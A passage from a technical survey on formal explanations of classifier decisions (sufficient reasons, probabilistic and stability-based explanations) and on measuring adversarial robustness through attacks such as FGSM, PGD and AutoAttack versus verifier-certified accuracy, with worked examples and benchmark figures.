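Their example is a network with two inputs, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5. At (0.7, 0.2) the two classes score 1.4 and 0.4. When x₂ is free, the first score stays at 1.1 or above and the second at 1.0 or below, so x₂ can be left free without calling the solver. When x₁ is free instead, the score intervals overlap, so the solver is needed to check whether the decision can change. It would find that the scores tie when x₁ falls to 0.2, so x₁ has to stay fixed.

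The largest saving was 89 percent, on 64-feature images of digits with a network of six layers of 12 neurons. The average time per explanation fell from about 19 seconds to 2. But the method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. On the largest network for 784-pixel digits, the solver's total time for 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the whole computation still took 2,513 seconds. By these figures, the added steps account for almost all the remaining time, although Gomes and colleagues describe them as minimal overhead. A better implementation of the bounds could probably save much more time.

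In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) split the ranges of up to three features in half and query each piece separately. A narrower range makes more neurons stable, so each piece has fewer yes-or-no variables. The feature can be left free only if the proof succeeds on every piece, so one counterexample is enough to keep it fixed.

On networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, three cuts saved 40 percent of the time on heart-disease data and 37 percent on Australian credit data. They made computing explanations slower on car data, where they removed no variables. With two hidden layers, cutting never helped. Overall, three cuts saved time on only five of the 15 networks. Queiroz and colleagues chose the features to cut at random, so a better choice could improve these results. But three cuts split the problem into eight pieces, which can mean eight queries where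 one was enough.

The two methods change only the time it takes to find the explanations. Every network in the two papers has fewer than 100 neurons, so explanations without a distance limit are still confined to very small networks.

### Do hundreds of pixels explain anything?

A list of 322 features is too long to make sense of, so the best argument for such explanations is that people can view them as pictures. For an image of a 2, VeriX fixes pixels in the white stroke and also some in the black background, where extra strokes would make the digit a 0 or a 3. Tools that highlight only the visible shape would not show that the network also depends on the absence of those strokes. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and the fixed pixels mostly followed the painted lines, as one would hope.

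Such pictures are easy to overinterpret. VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first, so the pixels that remain tend to be the sensitive ones, and a picture that looks sensible does so partly because of this order. A random order can give a more scattered picture with the same guarantee. A free pixel is also not necessarily irrelevant. With ε = 0.05, the proof covers only changes of up to 5 percent of the brightness range, so turning a free pixel from black to white could still reverse the decision.

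The distance limit also makes one of the paper's comparisons unfair. Wu and colleagues report that 100 percent of VeriX's explanations are robust, but only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digit images. They tested each Anchors explanation by keeping its pixels and overlaying the rest with other images, and counted it as robust only if the decision stayed the same through 1,000 such changes. These changes were far larger than ε, the limit within which VeriX's explanations are robust.

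The length of an explanation may be more useful than its contents. On the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the length and the network's confidence whether a decision was right. It was right for 82 percent of digits and 73 percent of traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Length also helped detect images of a different kind from those the network was trained on. When they gave traffic signs to the convolutional digit network, a randomly chosen sign had a longer explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98 percent of the time. However, computing a length takes tens of seconds, while the network's confidence requires no extra computation.

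None of this shows that the pictures help anyone understand a decision. Wu and colleagues leave for future work whether the explanations are useful to people. For images, it seems best to regard them as certificates that happen to name pixels. They are more promising for data with a few meaningful features, because a reader can make sense of "income and repayment history" but not of pixel 413.

### Networks that add up small parts

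The structure of some networks makes even smallest explanations easy to find. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs to get a score. Suppose the score is 3.5, a score of at least 0 means "yes", and the worst changes to three features would lower it by 1, 2 and 4. We can free the first two features, since together they lower the score by at most 3, and fix only the third. Freeing features in this order, starting with the one that can lower the score least and stopping before the decision could change, gives a smallest sufficient reason. FAME uses the same budget calculation, but here it is exact because the score is a sum with one term per feature. Refaeli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of verifier queries grows only linearly.

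These models are limited because no feature can change the effect of another. A high debt might matter only for applicants with a low income, and a sum of separate terms can't express that. Refaeli and colleagues therefore study models whose terms may depend on small groups of features, such as pairs. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as for networks in general, even if the size of the groups has a fixed limit.

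The trouble comes from features that appear in several terms. They offer two ways round it, and a small example shows the first. A model has a term for features 1 and 2 and another for features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 is free:

| Value of feature 2 | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive either way, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. *Strong sufficiency* allows feature 2 to take a different value in each term. With 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, the total is −4, so the set {1, 3} fails the test. Every set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but some sufficient sets, like this one, fail. The stricter test allows the program to bound each term separately and use an integer program to find the smallest set that passes.

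The other way is to train the model so that the overlaps stay small. If a chain of shared features links several terms, the program merges them into one. The calculation is feasible as long as each merged term depends on only a few features. Since no two merged terms share a feature, the result is a smallest sufficient reason in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets with ε = 0.1, against two versions of the deletion algorithm that used the same verifier. With terms for all pairs of features, strong sufficiency gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets, though it was the fastest method on eight. The models with small overlaps did better:

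| Dataset | New method | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 21% in 710 s | 55% in 2,991 s | 62% in 3,216 s |
| German credit | 31% in 216 s | 66% in 3,064 s | 55% in 1,619 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 20% in 40 s | 32% in 1,334 s | 24% in 168 s |
| California house prices | 15.7% in 50 s | 16.9% in 10 s | 15.8% in 10 s |

The percentages are the average share of the features included in an explanation. The new method gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets, as expected if its searches finish, and was the fastest on seven. On the house prices dataset, which has few features, the deletion algorithm came very close to the smallest size in a fifth of the time.

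Restricting the overlaps had little effect on accuracy. Compared with the models that had a term for every pair, the largest loss was about one percentage point, on house prices, and some models became slightly more accurate. The search gets harder as terms include more features. On bicycle-rental data, the method solved every instance with terms of up to three features, but did not always finish with four.

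These methods don't help with a network already trained in the usual way, so a developer has to choose an additive model from the start. For tabular data such as loan applications, that restriction seems worth accepting to get a provably sufficient reason that contains a fifth of the features instead of half.

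## Sufficient reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason has to rule out every exception, however rare, which often makes it long. If we tolerate a few exceptions, a much shorter list of features may be enough. Marques-Silva describes such probabilistic explanations as trading rigour for size.

To say how many exceptions are acceptable, we need a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold δ between 0 and 1. A set X is δ-sufficient for the decision on an instance v if

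Pr( κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ,

where x is a random input from the distribution. If δ is 1 and every input has some probability, this is an ordinary sufficient set.

A reason that only has to hold with high probability can be much smaller than one that must always hold. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the classifier returns "yes" if the weights of the positive features total at least 1,250. In the instance to be explained, every feature is positive. A sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 of the others. If only the first is fixed and a fair coin toss sets each of the rest, about 500 of them will be positive, twice as many as the decision needs. Subercaseaux and colleagues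 put the probability of a "yes" at 0.999999 or more. The chance of a "no" is in fact below 1 in 10⁵⁴, so there is little reason to require the other 250 features.

### Rare exceptions can be close

In that example, reversing the decision without changing the first feature takes 750 changes, but exceptions can be much closer to the instance. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features are free and that exactly one of their 1,024 combinations reverses the decision. If all combinations are equally likely, the decision persists with probability 1,023/1,024, or 99.9 percent. But the reversing combination may differ from the instance in only one feature, so a single typing error or deliberate change could reverse the decision.

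Even if the decision flipped at all ten inputs that are one change away, the probability would still be 99.0 percent. A uniform draw changes five of the ten features on average, so it seldom lands near the instance. This mismatch is worse than the one between distance and chance errors, because chance errors tend to leave most features unchanged.

Probabilistic explanations also no longer guarantee that everyone with the same fixed values gets the same decision. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who receives a 0.95-sufficient explanation for a rejected loan. Up to one in twenty applicants with the same listed features may have got the loan, and the customer cannot tell from the explanation how those applicants differed.

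### Fixing more features can lower the probability

Adding a feature to an ordinary sufficient set never does any harm. With probabilities it can. Take two yes-or-no features and a classifier that returns class 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The instance is (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely:

| Fixed features | Inputs that match | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0.75 |
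| x₁ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| x₂ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 |

Fixing x₁ at 1 removes two inputs that were both in class 1 and keeps the only exception.

This breaks the deletion algorithm, which relies on never having to try a feature twice. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the algorithm tries x₂ first. Freeing x₂ leaves only x₁ fixed, which lowers the probability to 0.5, below δ, so the algorithm fixes x₂ again. It then frees x₁ and returns {2}, although the empty set was good enough.

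A second pass would correct that mistake, but repeated passes don't always help. Suppose two features can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier returns class 1 unless exactly one of them equals 1. At (1, 1), the probability of class 1 is 1 with both features fixed, 1/3 with either one fixed, and 5/9 with neither fixed. With δ at 0.5, a search that frees one feature at a time stops with both fixed, a result researchers call locally minimal. The empty set also meets the threshold, but the search would have to free both features at once to reach it.

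*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) responds by changing the definition. ("Relevant set" is another name for a δ-sufficient set.) It limits the probability that a random input both matches the fixed features and gets another class. Fixing more features never increases the number of such inputs, so one pass of the deletion algorithm finds a minimal set. This takes polynomial time for decision trees and for decision diagrams that allow fast counting.

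The new limit, however, is easy to misread, because it applies to exceptions as a share of all inputs, not of the inputs that match the explanation. Five fixed yes-or-no features match only 1 in 32 inputs, or 3.1 percent, so any five features satisfy a limit of 5 percent, even if nearly every matching input gets another class. In an example from the paper, a limit of 3 percent shortens an explanation from five features to two. According to the paper, 2.7 percent of all inputs match those two features and get the other class. But only a quarter of all inputs match them, so the exceptions make up about 11 percent of the matching inputs.

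### The distribution is part of the claim

The same set of features can be a good or a bad explanation depending on which inputs we expect. Patient 1 is positive on all three pregnancy tests. If we fix only the blood test, the decision stays "yes" whenever the urine test or the scan is positive. So the blood test alone is a better explanation the more likely we are to see at least one of those positive results.

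| Distribution of the other results | Probability that "yes" persists |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | 75% |
| Half of those tested are pregnant, each test is wrong 10% of the time | 91% |
| One in ten is pregnant, each test is wrong 10% of the time | 59% |

The blood test is 0.9-sufficient in the second row but far from it in the third, even though the classifier and the patient are the same. A clinic whose patients change would therefore have to recompute its explanations, but the positive scan guarantees a "yes" in any clinic.

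The uniform distribution is popular because it is easy to calculate with, but it gives weight to combinations that never occur, such as images of static. A distribution learned from data describes realistic inputs better, and it seems clearly preferable for telling applicants how people like them fare. But it gives little information about inputs unlike those in the data, and an attacker has no reason to choose typical inputs.

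### Anchors

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018, tests a candidate set of features by running the classifier on altered copies of the instance that keep those features. It accepts the set if the estimated share of copies with the same class as the instance is high enough. This share is the explanation's precision, and the default target is 95 percent. Because Anchors estimates precision from a sample, it doesn't prove that the set is sufficient.

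Its definition sounds stronger than a 95 percent target. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes the definition as a rule such that changes to the other features "do not matter", and argues that such a rule should pass an exact check, like the one Ignatiev and colleagues applied to LIME. But a single exception is enough to fail that check, so it is a harsh test of a method with a 95 percent target.

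Measuring the precision is fairer. Izza and colleagues did so for decision trees on five datasets, and compared Anchors with their own method at a limit of 1 percent and with exact sufficient reasons, whose precision is always 100 percent:

| Dataset (features) | Anchors: length, precision | Limit of 1%: length, precision | Exact: length |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 5.3, 87.8% | 3.3, 85.7% | 5.1 |
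| allhyper (29) | 1.2, 89.5% | 3.0, 98.4% | 4.4 |
| ann-thyroid (21) | 1.3, 96.4% | 1.4, 96.9% | 3.9 |
| fars (29) | 9.0, 73.5% | 2.0, 75.2% | 5.9 |
| kddcup (41) | 2.6, 23.1% | 4.4, 53.7% | 11.4 |

Anchors reached its target on one dataset out of five. On two datasets its explanations were longer on average than the exact ones, so users gave up the guarantee without getting shorter explanations. The last row also shows that an explanation can meet a limit of 1 percent under the changed definition even when almost half of the matching inputs are exceptions.

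Izza and colleagues say that they used Anchors' own measure of precision, which should favour Anchors. But their definitions weight all inputs equally. If they also drew the test inputs with equal probability, some of Anchors' shortfall would come from the change of distribution rather than from poor estimates.

### Decisions made before all the features are known

The probability in these definitions predates Anchors. Research on medical and other decisions under uncertainty calls it the same-decision probability, the chance that observing further features would not change a decision. Darwiche gives the example of a doctor who will operate if the probability of a condition exceeds 90 percent, but who could order more tests first.

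Suppose the doctor's current estimate is 60 percent, so the decision is not to operate, and a test is available that is right 95 percent of the time. The test has a 59 percent chance of coming back positive, and a positive result would raise the estimate to about 97 percent and reverse the decision. The same-decision probability is therefore 41 percent, and the test is well worth ordering. If the estimate were 20 percent, a positive result would raise it only to about 83 percent. The decision would then be the same whatever the result, so the same-decision probability would be 100 percent and the test would be useless for making this decision.

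To assess an explanation, we treat the features it leaves free as if we had not yet observed them, and ask how likely the classifier is to make the same decision once we do.

Computing the number exactly is very hard. Darwiche places deciding whether it exceeds a given value among the hardest problems in the class PP^PP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether, for most settings of one group of variables, most settings of a second group make a formula true. Computing the number exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models.

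### Working with a learned distribution

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, avoid this obstacle by looking for the features that maximise an easier quantity, the expected prediction. This is the classifier's average output when those features are fixed and the rest follow a distribution learned from data. They represent the distribution as a probabilistic circuit, a model that allows exact calculation of many probabilities. For tree-based classifiers, they can compute the expected prediction efficiently.

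A high average output also guarantees a high same-decision probability. Let T be the output needed for a "yes", E the expected prediction, and U an upper limit on the output with the chosen features fixed. If the "yes" persists with probability p, the output is at most U in those cases and below T in the others, so E is less than pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives

p > (E − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5, E = 0.9 and U = 1, the decision provably persists with probability above 0.8, but only for inputs drawn from the learned distribution. The greedy feature search may miss better sets.

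Wang and colleagues tested the method on a tree-based classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. They estimated each same-decision probability from 10,000 samples of the learned distribution and averaged the results over 50 images. Explanations from Anchors, with a target of 0.95, averaged only 0.66. Their method averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. The comparison favours their method because it optimises for the same distribution that they used to score the explanations. On census data with 11 features, Anchors did much better, averaging 0.98 with a mean of two features.

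In the census data, the smallest ordinary sufficient reasons, which give an absolute guarantee, contained 39 percent of the features on average (about four), while 18 percent (two) were enough for a probability of 0.95. Saving about two features hardly seems worth giving up a proof. Wang and colleagues expect a larger gap with more features, and the ten pixels for digits suggest that they are right.

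### Complexity, and an escape for linear models

Allowing exceptions makes explanations shorter but usually harder to find. Subercaseaux and colleagues collect the known results for finding a smallest set:

| Classifier | No exceptions (δ = 1) | Exceptions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, yes-or-no features | polynomial time | not polynomial unless counting problems are easy |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP |
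| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

For decision trees, a minimal set can be found in polynomial time if no exceptions are allowed, but even this becomes hard once they are. Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard in general, for both trees and networks.

Linear models are easier to handle, and the difficulty is in computing the probability to many decimal places. Few users need that precision, so Subercaseaux and colleagues let the threshold δ vary slightly. A user who asks for 95 percent would presumably accept 94.9997 percent, and a tiny change in δ can make the explanation much shorter.

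Their algorithm first ranks the features by how much they support the decision. In one of their examples, the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and the threshold is 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 6, so the decision is "yes". Flipping the first, third or fourth feature would lower the score by 5, 3 or 2 respectively, and flipping either of the others would raise it. Fixing the first, third and fourth features in turn raises the probability of a "yes" from 1/4 to 1/2, then 7/8, then 1. They prove that, under the uniform distribution, the top k features are always the best k to fix, so the algorithm only has to find the right k.

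The algorithm uses binary search and estimates each probability from random samples. An estimate can cause an error in the search only if the true probability is very close to the threshold. The algorithm therefore picks its threshold at random within the permitted tolerance, so the two are unlikely to be that close. It provably returns a smallest set for the threshold it picked, except with a small failure probability that the user chooses.

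Although the running time is polynomial, Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that the method already takes a lot of computation with 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. By their formula, each step of the search would need more than a hundred million random inputs. The method also requires yes-or-no features and a uniform distribution, which rules out most real loan data.

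They also prove that for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal set is minimal, even if some features are more often positive than others. Simple deletion therefore always reaches a minimal set for these models, which it failed to do in the example with three values.

### Explanations that survive more information

Tools that rank features, such as LIME and SHAP, can also supply a set, usually the top-scoring quarter of the features. A common test is to show the classifier only those features and blank out the rest. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which an image classifier still recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest, but changes its answer to "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed.

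They call an explanation stable if revealing more features never changes the prediction. This is weaker than sufficiency, because a hidden feature can only stay blank or return to its value in the instance. There are still too many combinations to check, so they prove stability for up to r additional features. They also prove that hiding up to r features outside the explanation doesn't change the prediction for the full image.

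The proof needs a smoothed classifier, as in randomized smoothing, but the noise consists of blanking features at random. Each class's score is an average over copies of the input in which every feature survives with probability λ. A newly revealed feature matters only in the copies where it survives, so it can move a score by at most λ. The gap between the two highest scores therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, which gives

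r = (highest score − second-highest score) / 2λ.

With scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so revealing any two features is safe. Xue and colleagues choose the blanking patterns so that 64 runs of the network give the exact average. The proof therefore has no sampling error, but it applies only to the smoothed classifier.

The guarantee is narrow because the gap cannot exceed 1, so r cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is one feature for λ = 1/2 and four for λ = 1/8. Lowering λ further hides more of every image and reduces accuracy. Xue and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 photographs, each divided into 64 patches. They also ran an attack on 250 photographs, and the explanations often withstood it even when it could alter up to half of the patches, so the proved values of r are probably very conservative.

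Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, estimate stability instead of proving it. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a set of up to r more features, chosen uniformly at random, is revealed. They estimate it by sampling, which works for any classifier without smoothing, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of features. About 740 samples give the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

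If none of 688 samples changes the prediction, we can be 99.9 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the additions do. The paper therefore goes too far when it speaks of certifying "hard" stability, which allows no exceptions. In its tests on photographs, an explanation shows 49 of 196 patches, and there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three more. About 5,300 of these could change the prediction without exceeding the 1 percent limit. Almost 98 percent of the combinations reveal exactly three patches, so the results for single patches barely affect the overall rate. Even if each of the 147 hidden patches changed the prediction when revealed alone, 99.97 percent of the combinations could still leave it unchanged.

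The rate is more useful for comparing tools. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than two gradient-based methods, and all four beat a random choice of patches. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues' guarantees extend to far larger r than the earlier ones, which is why they report them as stronger, but the new guarantees cover most additions rather than all of them.

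### Networks trained to supply their own reasons

All these methods explain a network after training. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, instead train a network to output a set of features together with its decision. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a class and a score for every feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The second pass keeps those features and replaces the rest. Training penalises wrong classes, any change of class on the second pass, and long explanations.

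The replacement values determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can be a fixed blank value, random values, or the result of an attack that alters the free features within a stated distance. The last option is meant to produce distance-restricted sufficient reasons. But training only encourages sufficiency, and nothing checks whether the set that the network returns for a new input is sufficient.

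Bassan and colleagues measured how often the explanations withstood an attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.12, and compared them with Anchors explanations of ordinary networks:

| Images | Self-explaining: size, withstood attack | Anchors: size, withstood attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.4%, 99.3% | 9.0%, 97.5% | +0.15 points |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0%, 90.4% | 20.9%, 86.5% | −1.96 points |
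| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.5%, 80.9% | 20.3%, 88.9% | −4.7 points |

The explanations are tiny and take about a ten-thousandth of a second to compute for a photograph, compared with two minutes for Anchors. But on ImageNet almost one in five failed, and a stronger attack could find more failures. The comparison also involves different networks. Training against attacks tends to make decisions more robust, and a decision that is already robust within the limit needs no fixed features. Some of the explanations may therefore be short more because the network is robust than because the pixels were well chosen.

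On text, the networks needed longer explanations. In a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the network trained with random replacements kept 54 percent of the words, and 95 percent of its explanations preserved the decision under such replacements. Anchors kept 10 percent of the words, and 35 percent of its explanations preserved the decision. Accuracy on text fell by less than one percentage point.

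If the network is small enough for a verifier to handle, one query per decision could determine whether the proposed set is sufficient within the chosen distance, whereas a search from scratch requires hundreds.

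## Adversarial robustness measured by attacks, and how it differs from proof

Verifiers can take minutes per image even on small networks, so researchers usually estimate the robustness of larger networks by attacking them. For each test input, they search for a change of size at most ε that reverses the decision. The attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the search finds no such change. Many papers call this figure "robust accuracy", although a failed search doesn't show that a decision is robust.

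### How an attack searches

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it rises as the score of the right class falls relative to the others. Its gradient gives the effect of a small change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

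Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the region and takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step moves a feature more than ε from its original value, PGD moves the feature back to the limit.

The network with two hidden neurons from the section on verification shows how an attack can miss. The margin of class A is

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5,

and the decision at (1, 1) is A, with a robustness of 1.25. For ε = 1.5 there are therefore adversarial examples, such as (0.5, −0.5), where the margin is −0.5. At (1, 1), lowering either feature lowers the margin (if we follow the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at its bend), so FGSM lowers both by 1.5 and arrives at (−0.5, −0.5). Both neurons output 0 there, the margin is 0.5, and the class is still A.

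PGD can do better. Suppose it starts at (1.2, 0.4) and takes steps of 0.3. Both neurons are active, so the margin is 2x₂ + 0.5. Three steps lower x₂ to −0.5, where the margin is −0.5 and the class is B. But from any start with x₁ below x₂, PGD ends in a flat area where the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Half of all starts have x₁ below x₂, so a single run would miss the adversarial examples half the time, and ten runs would all miss about once in a thousand.

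Researchers combine several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) counts an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. Suppose two attacks each reverse 100 of a network's 900 correct decisions on 1,000 inputs. Either attack alone gives an attacked accuracy of 80 percent. If 60 of the reversed decisions are common to both attacks, together they reverse 140, and the attacked accuracy falls to 76 percent.

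### Bounds from above and below

The quantity we would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that no change of size at most ε reverses. The figures we can measure lie on either side of it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy is the ordinary kind, on unaltered inputs. The inequalities hold for these reasons:

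- A sound verifier proves only true claims, so every decision that it certifies really is ε-robust.
- No attack can reverse an ε-robust decision, so every correct ε-robust decision survives.
- Attacked accuracy counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack.

All four figures must refer to the same classifier, test inputs, distance and ε. They depend on accuracy as well as robustness. The test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes of equal size, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 10 percent on all four measures even though it is perfectly robust.

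Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right. An attack reverses 250 of those decisions, and a verifier proves 500 of the 900 robust. The clean accuracy is 90 percent, the attacked accuracy is 65 percent (900 − 250 = 650 inputs), and the certified accuracy is 50 percent. The true robust accuracy lies between 50 and 65 percent.

The gap consists of the 150 correct decisions that the attack did not reverse and the verifier did not prove robust. Some of them may have adversarial examples that a better attack would find. Others may be robust but unproven because the verifier's bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. If we run a complete verifier for longer, it might find adversarial examples for 40 of the inputs, prove 90 robust and leave 20 undecided. In that case, missed adversarial examples account for at least 4 points of the gap and missed proofs for at least 9. The remaining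 2 points could belong to either, so the true robust accuracy is between 59 and 61 percent.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives real figures of this kind. It compares α,β-CROWN with a new verifier, SOCP-cert, on 200 CIFAR-10 images. The attack is PGD, and the distance is l-infinity:

| Network's training method | ε | Clean | Attacked | Certified, SOCP-cert | Certified, α,β-CROWN |
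|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 1/255 | 54.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepPoly | 1/255 | 59.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 54.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

In the last row, the bounds are equal, so exactly 79 of the 200 decisions are both correct and robust. In the first row, the new verifier narrows the gap from two percentage points to one, a difference of two images. The gaps are small partly because developers trained these networks to be easy to certify.

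Even an exact figure for 200 images is only an estimate for images in general, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A larger sample would be slow to check. α,β-CROWN took about 120 seconds per image and SOCP-cert about 305, so checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another would take about two weeks with α,β-CROWN and about five weeks with SOCP-cert.

### Defences that failed against better attacks

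A classifier can resist a particular attack without being robust. Suppose it rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before it computes a score. A tiny change in a feature then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient without the rounding step or by trying random changes.

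Training can produce a similar illusion by accident. Adversarial training, the most popular defence, attacks each training input and trains the network on the altered version. It takes the least computation with FGSM, which needs only one step. But networks trained this way can suffer catastrophic overfitting, where they still withstand FGSM but their accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, so testing only with FGSM would miss the failure. De Palma, Durand and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024). With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the collapse came about halfway through 30 rounds of training. With a limit of 24/255, accuracy under PGD was already zero by the third round, while accuracy under FGSM was high.

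Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that these attacks are difficult to design well. Several developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but many of those defences failed against better attacks.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and differ from one defence to the next, so their results are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a standard test in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It includes versions of PGD and a random search, which doesn't use gradients and so can succeed where rounding or a similar trick has made them useless. According to *RobustBench*, almost all the defences in a large study with AutoAttack did worse than their original papers had reported.

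RobustBench introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, which ranks more than 120 models with AutoAttack as the standard test. The organisers restrict which models can enter, to keep out defences that only disable gradients. They also welcome adaptive attacks, in case developers start to tailor their defences to AutoAttack. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, that model's score goes down.

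On an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, adding another attack lowered the scores of two of the top three entries only slightly, from 65.88 to 65.87 percent and from 64.64 to 64.58 percent. These small drops are some evidence that the scores are accurate, but weaker evidence than a proof, because attacks that follow the same gradients can fail on the same inputs.

### Scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's results in July 2026. These were the top models under AutoAttack:

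| Images | Distance and ε | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |

The 87 percent in the last row can't be compared directly with the 75 percent in the first, because the permitted changes differ. An l2 limit of 0.5 allows every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by only about 2.3/255, or one value to change by half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. All four models use MeanSparse, a technique from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries, so the scores may understate what was possible by 2026.

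Classifiers trained to resist attacks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity ranking, Bunzel found a published accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training. The robust versions were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. The ordinary networks are typically right about 96 percent of the time, so the robust ones make roughly three times as many mistakes. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two versions can also differ in training data and other details.

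Certified accuracy has its own benchmark, *CTBENCH* (2024), which covers deterministic proofs for l-infinity changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the best accuracy under attack is 75.28 percent, De Palma and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 29.02 percent with a seven-layer network trained on interval bounds. Methods that combine such bounds with attacks usually certify more, so this isn't a record. But the gap between the best certified accuracy and the best accuracy under attack is still large, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls it "ever-present".

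The two figures differ by 46 points mainly because they belong to different networks, which were built and trained differently. The seven-layer network's accuracy under attack is 29.43 percent, only 0.41 points above its certified accuracy, so weak attacks and loose proofs together account for only 0.41 points of the difference. For the network at the top of the leaderboard, 75.28 percent is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and another network's certified accuracy is not a lower bound for it.

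### Training on attacks or on bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in the region around each training input. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification, so developers use a substitute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input an attack found, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, derived from a verifier's bound on the margin.

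The attack on the two-neuron network gives an example. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the right class. For the instance (1, 1) and ε = 1.5:

| Quantity used in training | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input found by FGSM | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Worst input in the region | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −2.5 | 2.58 |

Adversarial training with FGSM would do little to correct this decision, because the attack makes it look fairly safe. The interval bound makes the decision look less safe than it is, so training on the bound would change the network more than necessary.

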